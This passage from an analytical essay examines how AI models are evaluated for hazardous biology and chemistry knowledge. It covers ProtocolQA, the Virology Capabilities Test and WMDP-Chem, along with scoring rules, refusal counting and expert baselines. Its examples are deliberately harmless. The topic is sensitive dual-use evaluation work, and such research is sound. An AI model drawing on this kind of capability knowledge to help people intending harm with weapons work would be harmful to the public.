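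Models do worse than good experts on the public protocols and better on the private ones. The opposite pattern would be more likely if models were mainly reciting protocols they had read. Much of the reversal comes from the experts' scores, which were far lower on the private protocols. That makes sense because a scientist can know a field's common procedures well without knowing another laboratory's practices. But different people took the two tests, and the marking may have been stricter on one, so the pattern is only weak evidence about how models get their answers.

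Extra computing and biology training made no visible difference on ProtocolQA. GPT-5.5 Pro has roughly ten times the computing budget of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 further on life-science data, yet all three score within a point of each other. On TroubleshootingBench, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is nine points ahead of GPT-5.5. Some of that lead may come from fewer refusals rather than more knowledge, because OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions.

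Refusals can make a large difference to some of GPT-6 Astra's scores. OpenAI reports each score twice, once as marked and once with every refusal counted as correct, and treats the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. The gap is about four points on ProtocolQA, 15 on TroubleshootingBench and 27 on the Gryphon set. It widens as the questions get closer to weapons work, which one would expect from a model trained to be careful about that subject.

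On the Gryphon set, the way OpenAI counts refusals decides whether the model passes the expert baseline. The two percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so the model refused or only partly answered 16 questions. It would reach the experts' 80% if it could correctly answer ten of those 16. It was right on 86% of the 44 questions it answered in full, so ten out of 16 is quite plausible, unless it tends to refuse the harder questions.

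OpenAI is considering retiring both TroubleshootingBench and the Gryphon set because it thinks they may be saturated. This is easy to accept for the Gryphon set, where several models score above 80% and a single question is worth 1.7 points. Saturation is an odd description of TroubleshootingBench, where GPT-6 Astra's answers are marked correct on fewer than half of the questions. Scores on TroubleshootingBench have stopped rising steadily from one model to the next, but this could have causes other than saturation. Some answer keys may be debatable, rubrics may reject good answers, or the remaining questions may require knowledge that the models lack, which would be a reason to keep the test.

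Small changes in the published scores are also hard to trust. In July, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6's score of 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench was lower than GPT-5.5's and attributed the difference to noise. But a month earlier, it had published a score of 44.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, which might explain the mismatch. With 156 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about eight points in either direction.

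### Would an attacker be using the wrong protocol?

Ho and Berg object that the errors in ProtocolQA are artificial and that it is unclear how well they reflect the mistakes people make. They also argue that a real attacker could read the correct public protocol, so it is doubtful what the test measures. They add that LAB-Bench was not designed to measure risky capabilities and draws on published information about biology in general.

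The PCR item with the planted temperature illustrates this point. A student with the published protocol would not set the machine to 80 °C. If she did so by accident, she could find the mistake by checking her settings against the protocol, without knowing why the temperature matters. A model that answers the item correctly has therefore done something the student would not need to do.

ProtocolQA still has some value. Correct protocols often fail, so working back from a bad result to its cause is a useful skill whether or not the instructions are right. The short-answer version can therefore still serve as a rule-out test, although a model can score well on it just by spotting numbers that look wrong.

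TroubleshootingBench addresses the point about the correct protocol fairly well. Its procedures are not available online, and where a writer adapted a published one, comparing the two would reveal the writer's own changes as well as any relevant differences. More importantly, the mistake is in what somebody did, so the student with the unmixed tube could reread the protocol and still believe she had followed it.

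The question set is still partly open to the criticism that it is artificial. OpenAI describes it as testing "real-world errors", but experts made the errors up, so their realism depends on the experts' experience. A question writer also needs a mistake that produces a clear failure and has an answer other experts will accept. Many real failures do not meet these requirements. Two things may have gone wrong at once, the result may be faint and ambiguous, or the experiment may work the next time and nobody learns why.

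The PCR question also has to include the clue that the student drew liquid from the top of an unmixed tube, or it could not be answered. In a real conversation with a model, she would probably leave this out because she doesn't know it matters, and the model would have to ask. None of the three OpenAI sets tests whether a model asks good questions before it offers a diagnosis, so scores on them may overstate how useful it would be to someone who cannot describe what went wrong.

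### Longer protocols and real changes

LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, including 125 in ProtocolQA2, the new version of ProtocolQA. The questions still use planted errors. Laurent and colleagues hired specialists who took protocols from public collections or supplied their own, some of them unpublished. Each specialist introduced an error, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would cause an unambiguous failure, and wrote a question that describes the result and asks for the error. The protocols are longer and more complex than in the original, and some questions supply the protocol as a PDF that the model has to search.

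On every type of task that the two benchmarks share, all the models compared were less accurate on LABBench2, by 26 to 46 percentage points. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic settings, in which a model may have to open files or find sources. The range also covers tasks such as literature searches and handling DNA sequences, so it doesn't measure how much harder the protocol questions became or how much of the drop comes from removing the answer options.

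ProtocolQA2 only partly answers Ho and Berg's objection. A solver cannot look up the unpublished protocols, but a model with web search could in principle find the published ones and compare them with the versions in the questions, as an attacker could. Requiring an unambiguous failure makes the questions fair to mark, but it excludes the faint and confusing results that take up much of a laboratory worker's time.

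Scientists often begin with a published protocol and adjust it until it works with their own instruments and reagents. Benchling, which sells software to laboratories, built a benchmark called BenchBench-Protocol from such adjustments. Singhal, in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, describes how Benchling and its outside experts identified the adjustments by studying thousands of experiments, had several experts review them, and turned them into tasks. Buntz (2026), in *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time*, adds that the company marks the answers against rubrics.

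For PCR, the record might show that a laboratory got no product with the published settings, then succeeded after lowering one temperature by four degrees. The question would describe the starting point and the problem, and the rubric would reflect the change that worked. Question writers therefore don't have to invent an error or guess its effect. The drawback is that other changes may also have worked, and some changes are matters of habit. Singhal says the company had to learn to separate idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning.

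Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 59.2% on the benchmark, GPT-5.6 scored 47.1%, and Kimi K3, an open model, scored 45.7%. Singhal's announcement doesn't include an expert score, so it doesn't show whether a working scientist would do better or worse than 59%. Singhal is a co-founder and the president of Benchling, and his announcement also offers the company's help to firms that want to evaluate and improve AI. Benchling therefore benefits if readers believe that models still need to improve at laboratory work. This is no reason to dismiss the scores, but an outside group would need to repeat the tests before anyone relied on the results.

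The failures that Singhal lists are more informative than the totals. In each case, the answer sounded sensible on paper. Models translated a measurement directly into a result without accounting for how the instrument was calibrated, treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it was not, and missed subtle changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

OpenAI has a similar set, Labwork Bench, which uses proprietary data to test whether models can link changes in real laboratory protocols to experimental results. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. In one document, OpenAI lists Labwork Bench among its tests of beneficial capability and TroubleshootingBench among its tests of dangerous capability. Both test much the same skill, so a model that gets better at helping scientists with failed experiments will usually also get better at helping people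 who intend harm.

### What a written question can carry

Some tacit knowledge, such as the misprinted primer, is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down. Once the question writer hears about it, a written question can test it fully, and a model can pass all of it on to a user. Rules of thumb, such as mixing a thawed tube or diluting a leaf extract, can also be put into words without loss, and a model can explain the reasons for them.

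Written questions are less good at testing how someone decides what to try next. Troubleshooting at the bench is usually a series of guesses. A student changes one thing, reruns the PCR, and uses the result to choose the next change. A good supervisor will suggest the cheap checks first. A question with one agreed answer tests only a single diagnosis. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that even their more realistic tasks leave out the physical work, unclear goals, and repeated attempts over days or weeks.

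Written questions are also weak at testing whether someone would notice a problem. An experienced worker sees that a liquid is slightly cloudy and stops. A written question has to mention the cloudiness, so the solver only has to interpret it. With a picture, the solver has to do some of the noticing, which is one reason SecureBio's virology questions include them.

Another kind of unwritten knowledge is physical skill, which Ho and Berg call "somatic" knowledge. A written question can describe a mistake in technique, but a model's answer cannot show whether a person following its advice would perform the technique correctly. For example, a laboratory pipette has two stops on its plunger, and a beginner who presses to the second one before drawing up liquid will take too much. A question writer can describe this mistake and ask why the PCR failed, and a model can give the right answer and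 explain what the beginner should do instead.

Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of the physical part of tacit knowledge. They report that expert virologists do not seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles to making a virus. They also argue that some tacit knowledge is not physical, so high scores should at least somewhat change the mind of anyone who treats tacit knowledge in general as the barrier. That seems right for unwritten facts and rules of thumb, which models now often know or can work out. It is less convincing for noticing and for choosing the next step, because in most of these questions the writer has already done the noticing and asks for only one step.

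## What does it mean that models outscore virologists?

The best-known comparison of AI models with human biologists comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's set of 322 troubleshooting questions. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in April 2025, and newer models score above 50%. These results support a smaller claim than that AI is now better at virology than virologists are. How much smaller depends on how SecureBio marks the questions and on the conditions under which the virologists answered them.

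### Photographs and lists of statements

SecureBio says the VCT covers the fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge needed for practical work in a virology laboratory. Many questions include an image. According to Ho and Berg, the writers wanted questions that matter in practice and that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real risks than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it explicitly targets tacit knowledge about working with viruses.

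A harmless question in the same style might show a photograph of an agar plate, a dish of nutrient jelly on which a student has tried to grow separate colonies of baker's yeast. The plate has one continuous smear of yeast instead, and there are small drops of water on the jelly. The solver must decide which of five statements could help explain the smear:

- The student picked up too much yeast.
- She never cleaned the wire loop between strokes.
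- Water on the surface let the cells spread.
- The jelly contained no nutrients.
- The yeast was dead.

The first three statements are correct. The last two can't be, because the yeast grew densely. A solver who overlooks the drops of water will select only the first two.

Testers can also run the VCT as a single-answer test or as an open-ended one graded with a rubric. SecureBio recommends the multi-select version and used it to test the virologists. Ho and Berg note that models do worse on this version than on the other two, so the format does not inflate the models' scores. It may still affect the comparison, because an open-ended exam might have helped the virologists more or less than it helped the models.

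### One wrong statement loses the question

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe the marking rule in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Each question has four to ten statements, and the solver must identify all the correct ones. The rule is the same for models and experts. The solver who missed the water drops would get no marks, despite getting four of the five judgments right.

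This rule turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in score. If a question has five statements and a solver's errors on them are independent, a solver who judges 75% of statements correctly will get the whole question right about 24% of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). At 85% per statement, that rises to 44%. These scores are close to the virologists' average and o3's score, respectively, so o3 could have scored about twice as high as the virologists by being ten percentage points better at judging single statements.

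The calculation also works in reverse. This table shows how often a solver would have to judge individual statements correctly to get each published score, again assuming independent errors.

| Published score | With 4 statements | With 5 statements | With 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.1% (virologists) | 69% | 74% | 86% |
| 43.8% (o3) | 81% | 85% | 92% |
| 52.0% (GPT-5.5, pre-release) | 85% | 88% | 94% |

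The models' lead is still substantial when counted by statement. With five statements per question, the virologists would misjudge about 26 of every 100 statements, o3 about 15 and GPT-5.5 about 12. "Twice the score" and "roughly half the mistakes" are both fair descriptions, but neither means that a model has twice the virologists' knowledge.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose three solvers take a test of ten questions with five statements each, and each misjudges ten of the 50 statements. The first makes one mistake in every question and scores zero. The second makes all ten mistakes in two questions and scores 80%. The third makes mistakes at random and would average about 31%. A virologist who knows some techniques thoroughly and others hardly at all would resemble the second solver. If the virologists' mistakes cluster in this way, their accuracy on single statements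 is lower than the table suggests.

Zhang and colleagues also used edit distance, which gives partial credit, to compare groups of novices. It counts how many statements a solver would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. For the yeast question, the solver who missed the water has an edit distance of one, while a solver who chose only "the yeast was dead" has a distance of four. Both score zero under the main rule. Edit distances for virologists and models would show whether the virologists' wrong answers were mostly near misses.

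### Three dozen virologists

The virologists' average comes from a small group. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts took portions of the test. Zhang and colleagues say the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. At that pace, the full test would take one person 80 to 161 hours, which may explain why the virologists answered only parts of it.

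Each virologist answered different questions, and some sets may have been harder than others. It is therefore fairer to compare the model with each virologist on the questions that person answered than to compare the two averages. By this measure, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialities. That would be 34 people if there were exactly 36 virologists.

Matching the questions to specialities favours the humans, because each virologist gets questions in the area they know best, while a model has to answer questions from every area of the test. The models' higher scores therefore can't be explained by virologists being tested outside their fields.

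Luck can still decide individual comparisons when an expert answers few questions. In SecureBio's results for World Class Biology, its set of short-answer questions on rare knowledge, the pre-release GPT-5.5 beat every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions.

Percentiles also stop being useful once a model outscores every virologist tested. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the pre-release GPT-5.5 had both done so on the VCT. A later model could score much higher than either, and its percentile would still be 100.

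Reports differ slightly on the virologists' average. Zhang and colleagues give 22.2%, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21.1%. The differences are too small to matter, and the figures probably all refer to the same people. If so, developers are still comparing each new model with a group that took the test once, in 2025. A new group would probably get a somewhat different average, but even at 30% it would be well behind the best models of 2026. Different test conditions could change the result more than a different group would.

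### Scores in 2026

In April 2026, SecureBio measured a VCT score of 52.0% for GPT-5.5, the highest of any model it had tested. The model refused none of the questions. Hindustan Times reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models that year. These figures may include newer models or different settings, such as more computing time per question. SecureBio also reports results separately for a text-only subset, so a score could refer to that subset rather than the full test with images. The best scores clearly rose after April 2025, but the published figures aren't comparable enough to calculate a rate of progress.

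Reflection AI reports that its model Beam scored 52%, tying for third place among the 13 models the company compared. Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The company that releases such a model cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it later. Scores well above the virologists' average are therefore no longer limited to models that a company controls. It is less certain that Beam matches GPT-5.5, because different organisations tested the two models.

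SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 percentage points for GPT-5.5's score. This presumably reflects how much the result varied between runs, so it is useful for comparing two models on the same 322 questions. With a different 322 questions, chance alone could move a score near 50% by about five points in either direction.

Readers also have to check which virology test a developer used. xAI's model card for Grok 4.6 lists both the VCT and a separate "Biosecurity VCT". Google DeepMind has sometimes reported the VCT under its old name, VMQA. OpenAI uses unpublished SecureBio virology questions under the name "Multi-Select Virology Troubleshooting".

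OpenAI's results suggest that the virology questions test specialised knowledge as well as general ability in biology. OpenAI says that its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every biological and chemical test in its system card except the virology questions. It attributes this exception to not having trained the model specifically on virology, although one model's lower score could have other causes.

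The highest reported score leaves more than a third of the VCT unsolved, but Anthropic described the test as saturated in its 2025 model card for Claude 4 because the model had exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake. A model that beats the experts can still have plenty of room to improve, and the test can still distinguish it from better models. Beating experts is easy to confuse with saturation because experts scored high on many older tests, so a model that beat them was already near the maximum score.

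The highest achievable score may be below 100%, though. Ho and Berg point out that the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. All-or-nothing marking also makes errors in the answer key matter more. If the key were wrong on 5% of statements, and each question had five, only about 77% of questions would have a fully correct key. For that share to fall to 50%, the key would have to be wrong on roughly 13% of statements. Ho and Berg consider a 50% limit implausible, given how extensively SecureBio reviewed the questions. The 2026 press figures, if accurate, support them, because a model could hardly score 61% if only half the questions had a fully correct key.

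### Time, money and colleagues

Thirty minutes is not long for a difficult troubleshooting question. A scientist with a failed experiment may think about it for days, and would look through old notes as well as the internet. The virologists might have scored higher with more time, although searching longer would help less than usual if the answers are not online. Their 22% also cannot be fairly compared with the 28% that novices with access to models scored on some VCT questions, because the novices had up to 90 minutes per question.

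Another SecureBio benchmark, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), gave its experts much longer. It tested models on three kinds of computer-based biology task. The researchers recruited biologists with PhDs or equivalent industry experience and checked their résumés. Each biologist had up to five hours for a task and received $200 for finishing it. The researchers banned AI assistance and enforced the ban by reviewing screenshots of the biologists' work and comparing their submissions with answers from models.

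Nine to 13 experts completed each task, with average scores from 20% to 33%. Every model that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. The experts spent 175 hours on about 35 submissions, an average close to the five-hour limit. Many probably ran out of time, so even this more generous limit may have lowered their scores.

Pay also affects how hard people try. The $200 fee works out to $40 an hour for someone who used the full five hours, and that may not attract the most sought-after specialists. A fixed fee gives people a reason to finish but little reason to check their work. A bonus for correct answers would better show what experts can do when the result matters to them. Models aren't paid, but testers choose how much computing time to give them, and SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at a very high setting.

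It can also be hard to decide who counts as an expert. The ABC-Bench tasks required both molecular biology and programming. Liu and colleagues recruited people with experience of both and, before marking, corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation. Some submissions still failed because of programming errors rather than biology. In many laboratories, a biologist would hand the programming to a programmer. The VCT avoids this problem by giving virologists questions from their own area.

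The ban on AI models is necessary, because otherwise the expert baseline would partly measure the models. The ban on consulting colleagues is less realistic, because the VCT tests tacit knowledge, which people often learn from colleagues. The virologists' score of 22.1% is a reasonable measure of what one specialist knows or can find alone, but it probably understates what the same specialist could work out in a laboratory with experienced colleagues.

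Groups can do much better than individuals. Hindustan Times says that the models scoring 55% to 61% match teams of top virologists, although it does not describe how the teams worked. A simple calculation shows that this is plausible. It assumes that each virologist judges 74% of statements correctly, as in the table above, that their errors are independent, and that the group decides each statement by majority vote. Three virologists would then judge 83% of statements correctly and get about 40% of five-statement questions right. Five would judge 89% of statements correctly and get about 54% of questions right.

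Real teams could do better or worse than this. Virologists who trained in similar laboratories may share misconceptions, and voting does not correct a mistake that everyone makes. But team members can also talk to each other, so one who notices the drops of water on the yeast plate can tell the rest. Pooling answers helped in at least one real case, where the consensus score of OpenAI's ProtocolQA scientists was 12 points above their median.

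A model can outscore every virologist who took the test and also be about as good as a small team of them. If a developer reports only the comparison with individuals, its model will look more advanced, or more dangerous, than if it reports the comparison with a team.

### The same pattern in other biology tests

SecureBio has built two text-only tests modeled on the VCT. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers common laboratory methods. The expert averages in this table come from Zhang and colleagues, and the model scores come from SecureBio's April 2026 assessment.

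| Test | Experts | GPT-5.5, pre-release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.2% | 52.0% | 29.8 points |
| HPCT | 31.0% | 64.7% | 33.7 points |
| MBCT | 32.5% | 56.2% | 23.7 points |

The model is far ahead on all three. Reflection AI found a similar gap on the HPCT, where Beam scored 61% and the experts 31%. But the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a coding model from Meta scored roughly the same as the experts on the MBCT. It gives the experts' median as 33.0%, close to their average of 32.5%, so a few unusually high or low scores are not distorting the MBCT baseline much.

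The experts' low MBCT score is a good reason not to treat these percentages as measures of competence. A panel of specialists chose the methods in the test because they are essential in any molecular biology laboratory. Biologists regularly use such methods successfully, yet the experts answered only about a third of the questions correctly. They presumably lost many marks because the questions concern unusual failures and getting one statement wrong makes the whole answer wrong. The virologists' 22.1% likewise doesn't mean that they can solve only a fifth of the problems in their own laboratories.

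SecureBio built all three of these tests and ABC-Bench, so their results do not independently confirm one another. If SecureBio's questions happen to suit models, all four comparisons could share that bias.

Other groups have found similar results. Ho and Berg plotted the scores of models and people on eleven question sets, most in biology. They took much of their data from a 2025 paper by Lennart Justen, *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, and some from a RAND study by Dev and colleagues, *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025). The sets range from school-style biology questions to tests of reading scientific papers and interpreting figures. Models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023 but were clearly ahead on most of the sets by mid-2025.

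The human scores in that comparison come from studies with different participants and conditions, so the size of the models' lead on any one test is hard to interpret. The finding that models generally score higher is more reliable, because many separate baselines would have to share the same kind of flaw for it to be wrong.

Whether models outscore experts can also depend on the question format. Models had nearly saturated the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, but OpenAI's models still trail the experts on the short-answer version.

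RAND returned to the subject in 2026 with a different method. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical technique common in educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each solver's ability and each question's difficulty. In one common version, the chance of a correct answer is

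1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the solver's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong solvers from weak ones. Suppose that a is 2 and that two models have abilities of 1 and 2. On an easy question with a difficulty of −2, both would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the question wouldn't help to tell them apart. On a question with a difficulty of 1.5, the weaker model would succeed 27% of the time and the stronger one 73%.

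Ellison and colleagues found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about models. Some tasks still distinguish between models, and recent models have improved mainly on difficult tasks that are thought to be relevant to real-world risks. The test scores do not confirm that relevance. The finding does show that a benchmark's average score can hide progress. If most questions are already easy for every model, a large improvement on the remaining hard ones will raise the average only slightly.

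The same technique could improve comparisons with people by placing experts who answered different questions on one scale, as long as the question sets overlap or the same models have answered all the questions. The comparison would then depend less on whether a virologist happened to get easy questions.

### Better at the questions

Each question describes a virology problem in writing, sometimes with a picture, and lists statements about it. The comparison supports the claim that the best models choose the right combination of statements more often than a typical specialist in that area who works alone for up to half an hour without AI. The lead is too large to be an accident of which virologists took part. The questions also test knowledge that is difficult to look up, which is why Ho and Berg think the result lends some credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs, though they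 remain sceptical of inferring uplift from such questions.

A model would have to do more than outscore virologists on the VCT to be a better virologist. Like other written troubleshooting tests, the VCT leaves out the physical work and the choice of what to try next. It also provides a list of statements, one or more of which are correct. A working scientist has no such list and may be facing a problem that nobody has seen before.

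A model that scores 52% makes at least one wrong judgment in nearly half of its answers, and in a laboratory a wrong judgment can waste a week of work. The score does not show whether the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful, because a blank answer and a confident mistake both score zero. A virologist who looked at a photograph and said "I'm not sure, ask someone who works with these cells" would also score zero, although that may be the most useful advice available.

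## What do the question sets for chemistry cover?

There is much less public evidence on hazardous knowledge in chemistry than in biology. Of the six question sets that come up most often, only WMDP-Chem is about chemistry, and it has fewer than a third as many items as WMDP-Bio.

Reflection AI's tests of its model Beam show the same imbalance. For biology, the company ran four expert-written question sets, each with a human score for comparison, as well as two computer-based design tasks, a refusal test and a small trial with 20 novices. For chemistry, it ran one question set, WMDP-Chem, without a human score. An outside evaluation and broader refusal tests supplemented that question set.

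The most likely reason for the gap is the scale of the possible harm. Li and colleagues say they want to reduce biological misuse because a catastrophic pandemic could lead to the collapse of civilisation. A chemical doesn't reproduce, so the harm depends on how much of it someone makes and releases. Testers with limited budgets for expert-written questions may therefore spend most of their money on biology. This is an inference about their motives, and it doesn't mean the chemical risk is small.

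### What the items ask

Li and colleagues divide the chemistry questions into eight categories. Aspirin, which students often make in class, can replace the hazardous materials to give a harmless example of each category.

| Category | Items | Share | A similar question about aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 130 | 32% | At what temperature does aspirin melt? |
| Synthesis | 78 | 19% | Why does the student warm the mixture? |
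| Deployment mechanisms | 65 | 16% | Where in the gut does a coated tablet dissolve? |
| Miscellaneous | 42 | 10% | Which related drugs also relieve pain? |
| Sourcing or procurement | 41 | 10% | Which suppliers sell the ingredients to schools? |
| Analysis or verification | 21 | 5% | How can the student tell whether her product is pure? |
| Purification | 20 | 5% | How can she remove leftover starting material? |
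| Avoiding detection | 15 | 4% | No harmless equivalent |

These counts are from the first release, which had 412 items. The set has since lost four items, which hardly changes the shares. "General knowledge" means the basic science of the target materials and their properties, so these items go beyond school chemistry. The set covers both explosives and chemical weapons, and a total score doesn't show which a model knows more about.

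The mix of categories makes the total score hard to interpret. A solver who knew every general-knowledge answer and guessed the rest would score about 49%, more than the 44.2% that Li and colleagues measured for Zephyr-7B. A solver who knew nothing about synthesis, purification or verification and guessed on those 119 items, but knew everything else, would score about 78%, as high as the best model's score in Reflection AI's comparison.

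Real models are unlikely to have such neat gaps, since a model that knows a compound's properties usually knows something about how chemists make it. But someone trying to make a weapon would need to get through every stage, so a tester would learn more from the lowest category score than from the total, which is an average.

Some categories have too few questions for a separate score to mean much. If a model's true accuracy on purification is 75%, chance alone could move its score on 20 questions by about 19 points in either direction. Only the larger categories, such as synthesis, have enough questions, and even there the margin is about ten points.

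A low total is easier to use than a high one. A model that knew about 27 of the 412 answers and guessed the others would score about 30%, so a model with that score is unlikely to have broad knowledge of the subject. This fits the general argument for treating WMDP as a rule-out test.

### Why nobody tried to remove the knowledge

Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions, WMDP-Chem, only to measure hazardous knowledge, not to test methods for removing it. They call the set useful for measurement but say they are less certain that removing chemical knowledge would improve safety enough to outweigh the harm to a model's general abilities.

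The concern is reasonable, because facts about how substances react, dissolve and evaporate matter in medicine, farming and manufacturing as well as in weapons. In biology, Li and colleagues think that some knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful for attack, and that a model could lose it without becoming much worse at ordinary biology. But their removal method made the models much worse at introductory virology. A similar attempt in chemistry might have made them worse at introductory chemistry.

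Dual use can't be the whole explanation, though. Li and colleagues accept that most cybersecurity knowledge helps defenders as well as attackers, yet they tried to remove it. They presumably expected a better trade-off in cybersecurity than in chemistry, but they don't set out the comparison.

Removing the biology and cybersecurity knowledge also lowered the chemistry scores slightly, from 44.2% to 40.5% for Zephyr-7B and from 54.4% to 50.2% for Yi-34B. Yi-34B lost about as much on a general exam, so its chemistry score may have fallen only because the model became slightly worse overall.

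Leaving chemistry out also makes it harder to judge how good the WMDP-Chem questions are. Li and colleagues tested the proxy with 122 withheld items, all about biology, so WMDP-Chem's value as a proxy depends on the question writers' judgement. O'Brien and colleagues checked WMDP-Bio for items that a model can answer without seeing the question, but their results don't show how many chemistry items have the same fault.

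### Scores from a single letter

Three other open-weight models did best in Reflection AI's comparison. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2% on the 408 items, GLM-5.2 scored 77.5% and Kimi K3 scored 77%. Beam scored 62.4%, and the lowest score was 58.6%. The top three are effectively tied, because only about five questions separate them.

In 2024, GPT-4 scored 59.7% on the first release of WMDP-Chem and 81.6% on WMDP-Bio, which left much more room for improvement in chemistry. The best open-weight models now score about 18 points higher than GPT-4 in chemistry, while Beam scores less than three points higher.

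Reflection AI used likelihood scoring, which relies on the model's probabilities, as the cloze format does, but here the model sees the question with all four options, labelled A to D, and the cue "Answer:". The tester takes the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. If a question about aspirin produced 40% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 10% for D, the model's answer would be A, and it would get the same mark as a model that gave A 99%.

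With this method, a model can't lose marks by refusing or by writing its answer in an unexpected form. It also can't reason before it answers. That may not matter for a question about a melting point, but it could for one that takes several steps. In its biology tests, Reflection AI let each model use its highest reasoning setting and write up to about 65,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Its chemistry tests are closer to measuring immediate recall, and some of the models would probably score higher if they could work through the questions first.

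The scoring method may also partly explain why Beam came first of 13 models on SecureBio's human pathogen test but scored nearer the bottom than the top on WMDP-Chem. Beam may know less chemistry than its rivals, or it may depend more on reasoning before it answers. Rerunning the 408 items with reasoning allowed would help distinguish these explanations.

Like Li and colleagues, Reflection AI warns that a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model could use its knowledge in a multi-step task, or that it would help someone who asked.

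The company is less careful when it concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". Li and colleagues removed sensitive questions before publishing the set, so no score on WMDP-Chem could show that a model's knowledge goes beyond that level. Only the outside evaluation could support the company's conclusion.

### The UK institute's private questions

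UK AISI's private tests fill some of these gaps because they use open answers and have expert baselines. AISI (2024) put 600-odd questions to five widely used models, which it identifies only by colours. The questions cover basic biology, advanced biology, automating biology, and advanced chemistry. The advanced chemistry questions require knowledge from particular papers or from laboratory experience. AISI describes the questions as "expert-written" but gives no details about the writers.

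The questions resemble requests for help with scientific work. Some are written as if by novices and are hard because they contain a misconception that the model has to detect. Others are written as if by experts and are hard because the subject is obscure or full of jargon.

In a harmless novice question, a student might write that her aspirin melts at 125 °C instead of the expected 135 °C, and that it can't contain leftover salicylic acid, the starting material, because that melts at about 159 °C. This is wrong because an impurity usually lowers a solid's melting point, even if the impurity itself melts at a higher temperature. A model that accepts her premise will mistakenly rule out salicylic acid and look for another cause.

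Three human experts with PhDs or relevant work experience answered each chemistry question. They knew the question format, could search the web and had up to an hour per question, at least twice as long as the virologists had on the VCT. Only the Green and Yellow models did worse than the experts overall. Green was marginally weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often than the other models.

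A language model marked each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect. AISI adjusted this grader to agree with human experts, then checked it on answers that weren't used for the adjustment. Less than 1% of the time, the grader marked an answer correct that the experts had marked incorrect, so completely wrong answers probably didn't inflate the scores.

Partial credit was a bigger problem. AISI measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two markers agree only as often as chance would produce:

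κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52 between the grader and the humans and 0.8 between the humans. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, these values correspond to agreement on about 71% and 88% of answers. Much of the disagreement was about what deserved a partial mark. The Yellow model's lower result is therefore less certain than it looks, because it depends on partial marks, which the grader handled worst.

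By December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, AISI had private question sets called Chemistry QA and Biology QA. Each contains more than 280 open-ended questions on general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of computational tools.

| Questions | Chemistry experts | Biology experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 48% | 38% |
| Troubleshooting questions only | 38% | 44% |

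In biology, the experts scored 38%. The best models of 2022 scored about 40% below that (roughly 23%), and those of 2025 scored up to 60% above it (roughly 61%). UK AISI gives no such figures for chemistry in its discussion of the results. In its summary, it describes chemistry as "fast catching up", which could mean catching up with the chemists or with the models' lead in biology.

Some of biology's apparent lead arises because AISI measures models relative to human experts in each field, and the chemists scored higher than the biologists. A model that scored 61% on both sets would be 60% above the biologists but only 27% above the chemists. To be 60% above the chemists, it would need 77% on the chemistry set. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models know more biology than chemistry.

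The groups may also differ in expertise. AISI accepted PhD holders or "equivalent professionals", such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know a lot about biological weapons and treaties but have little recent laboratory experience. If many of the biology experts had this background, the biology baseline would be easier to beat.

The troubleshooting part of Chemistry QA is a chemistry counterpart to the VCT. Its non-public questions imitate common problems in experimental work. According to AISI, a model first beat the experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and every frontier model it tests now does so. In biology, the experts score 44% and the most advanced models score almost 90% higher, or about 83%. The report gives the chemists' score as 38% but doesn't state the models' lead over them separately.

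These results are less useful to outsiders than VCT results. SecureBio and several developers publish VCT scores for named models, while AISI says its report is meant to show broad trends rather than compare models. Readers can learn that models have overtaken the experts but can't look up a particular model's chemistry score. The results also include no models released after October 2025, and AISI says checking its automated graders remains a significant part of its work.

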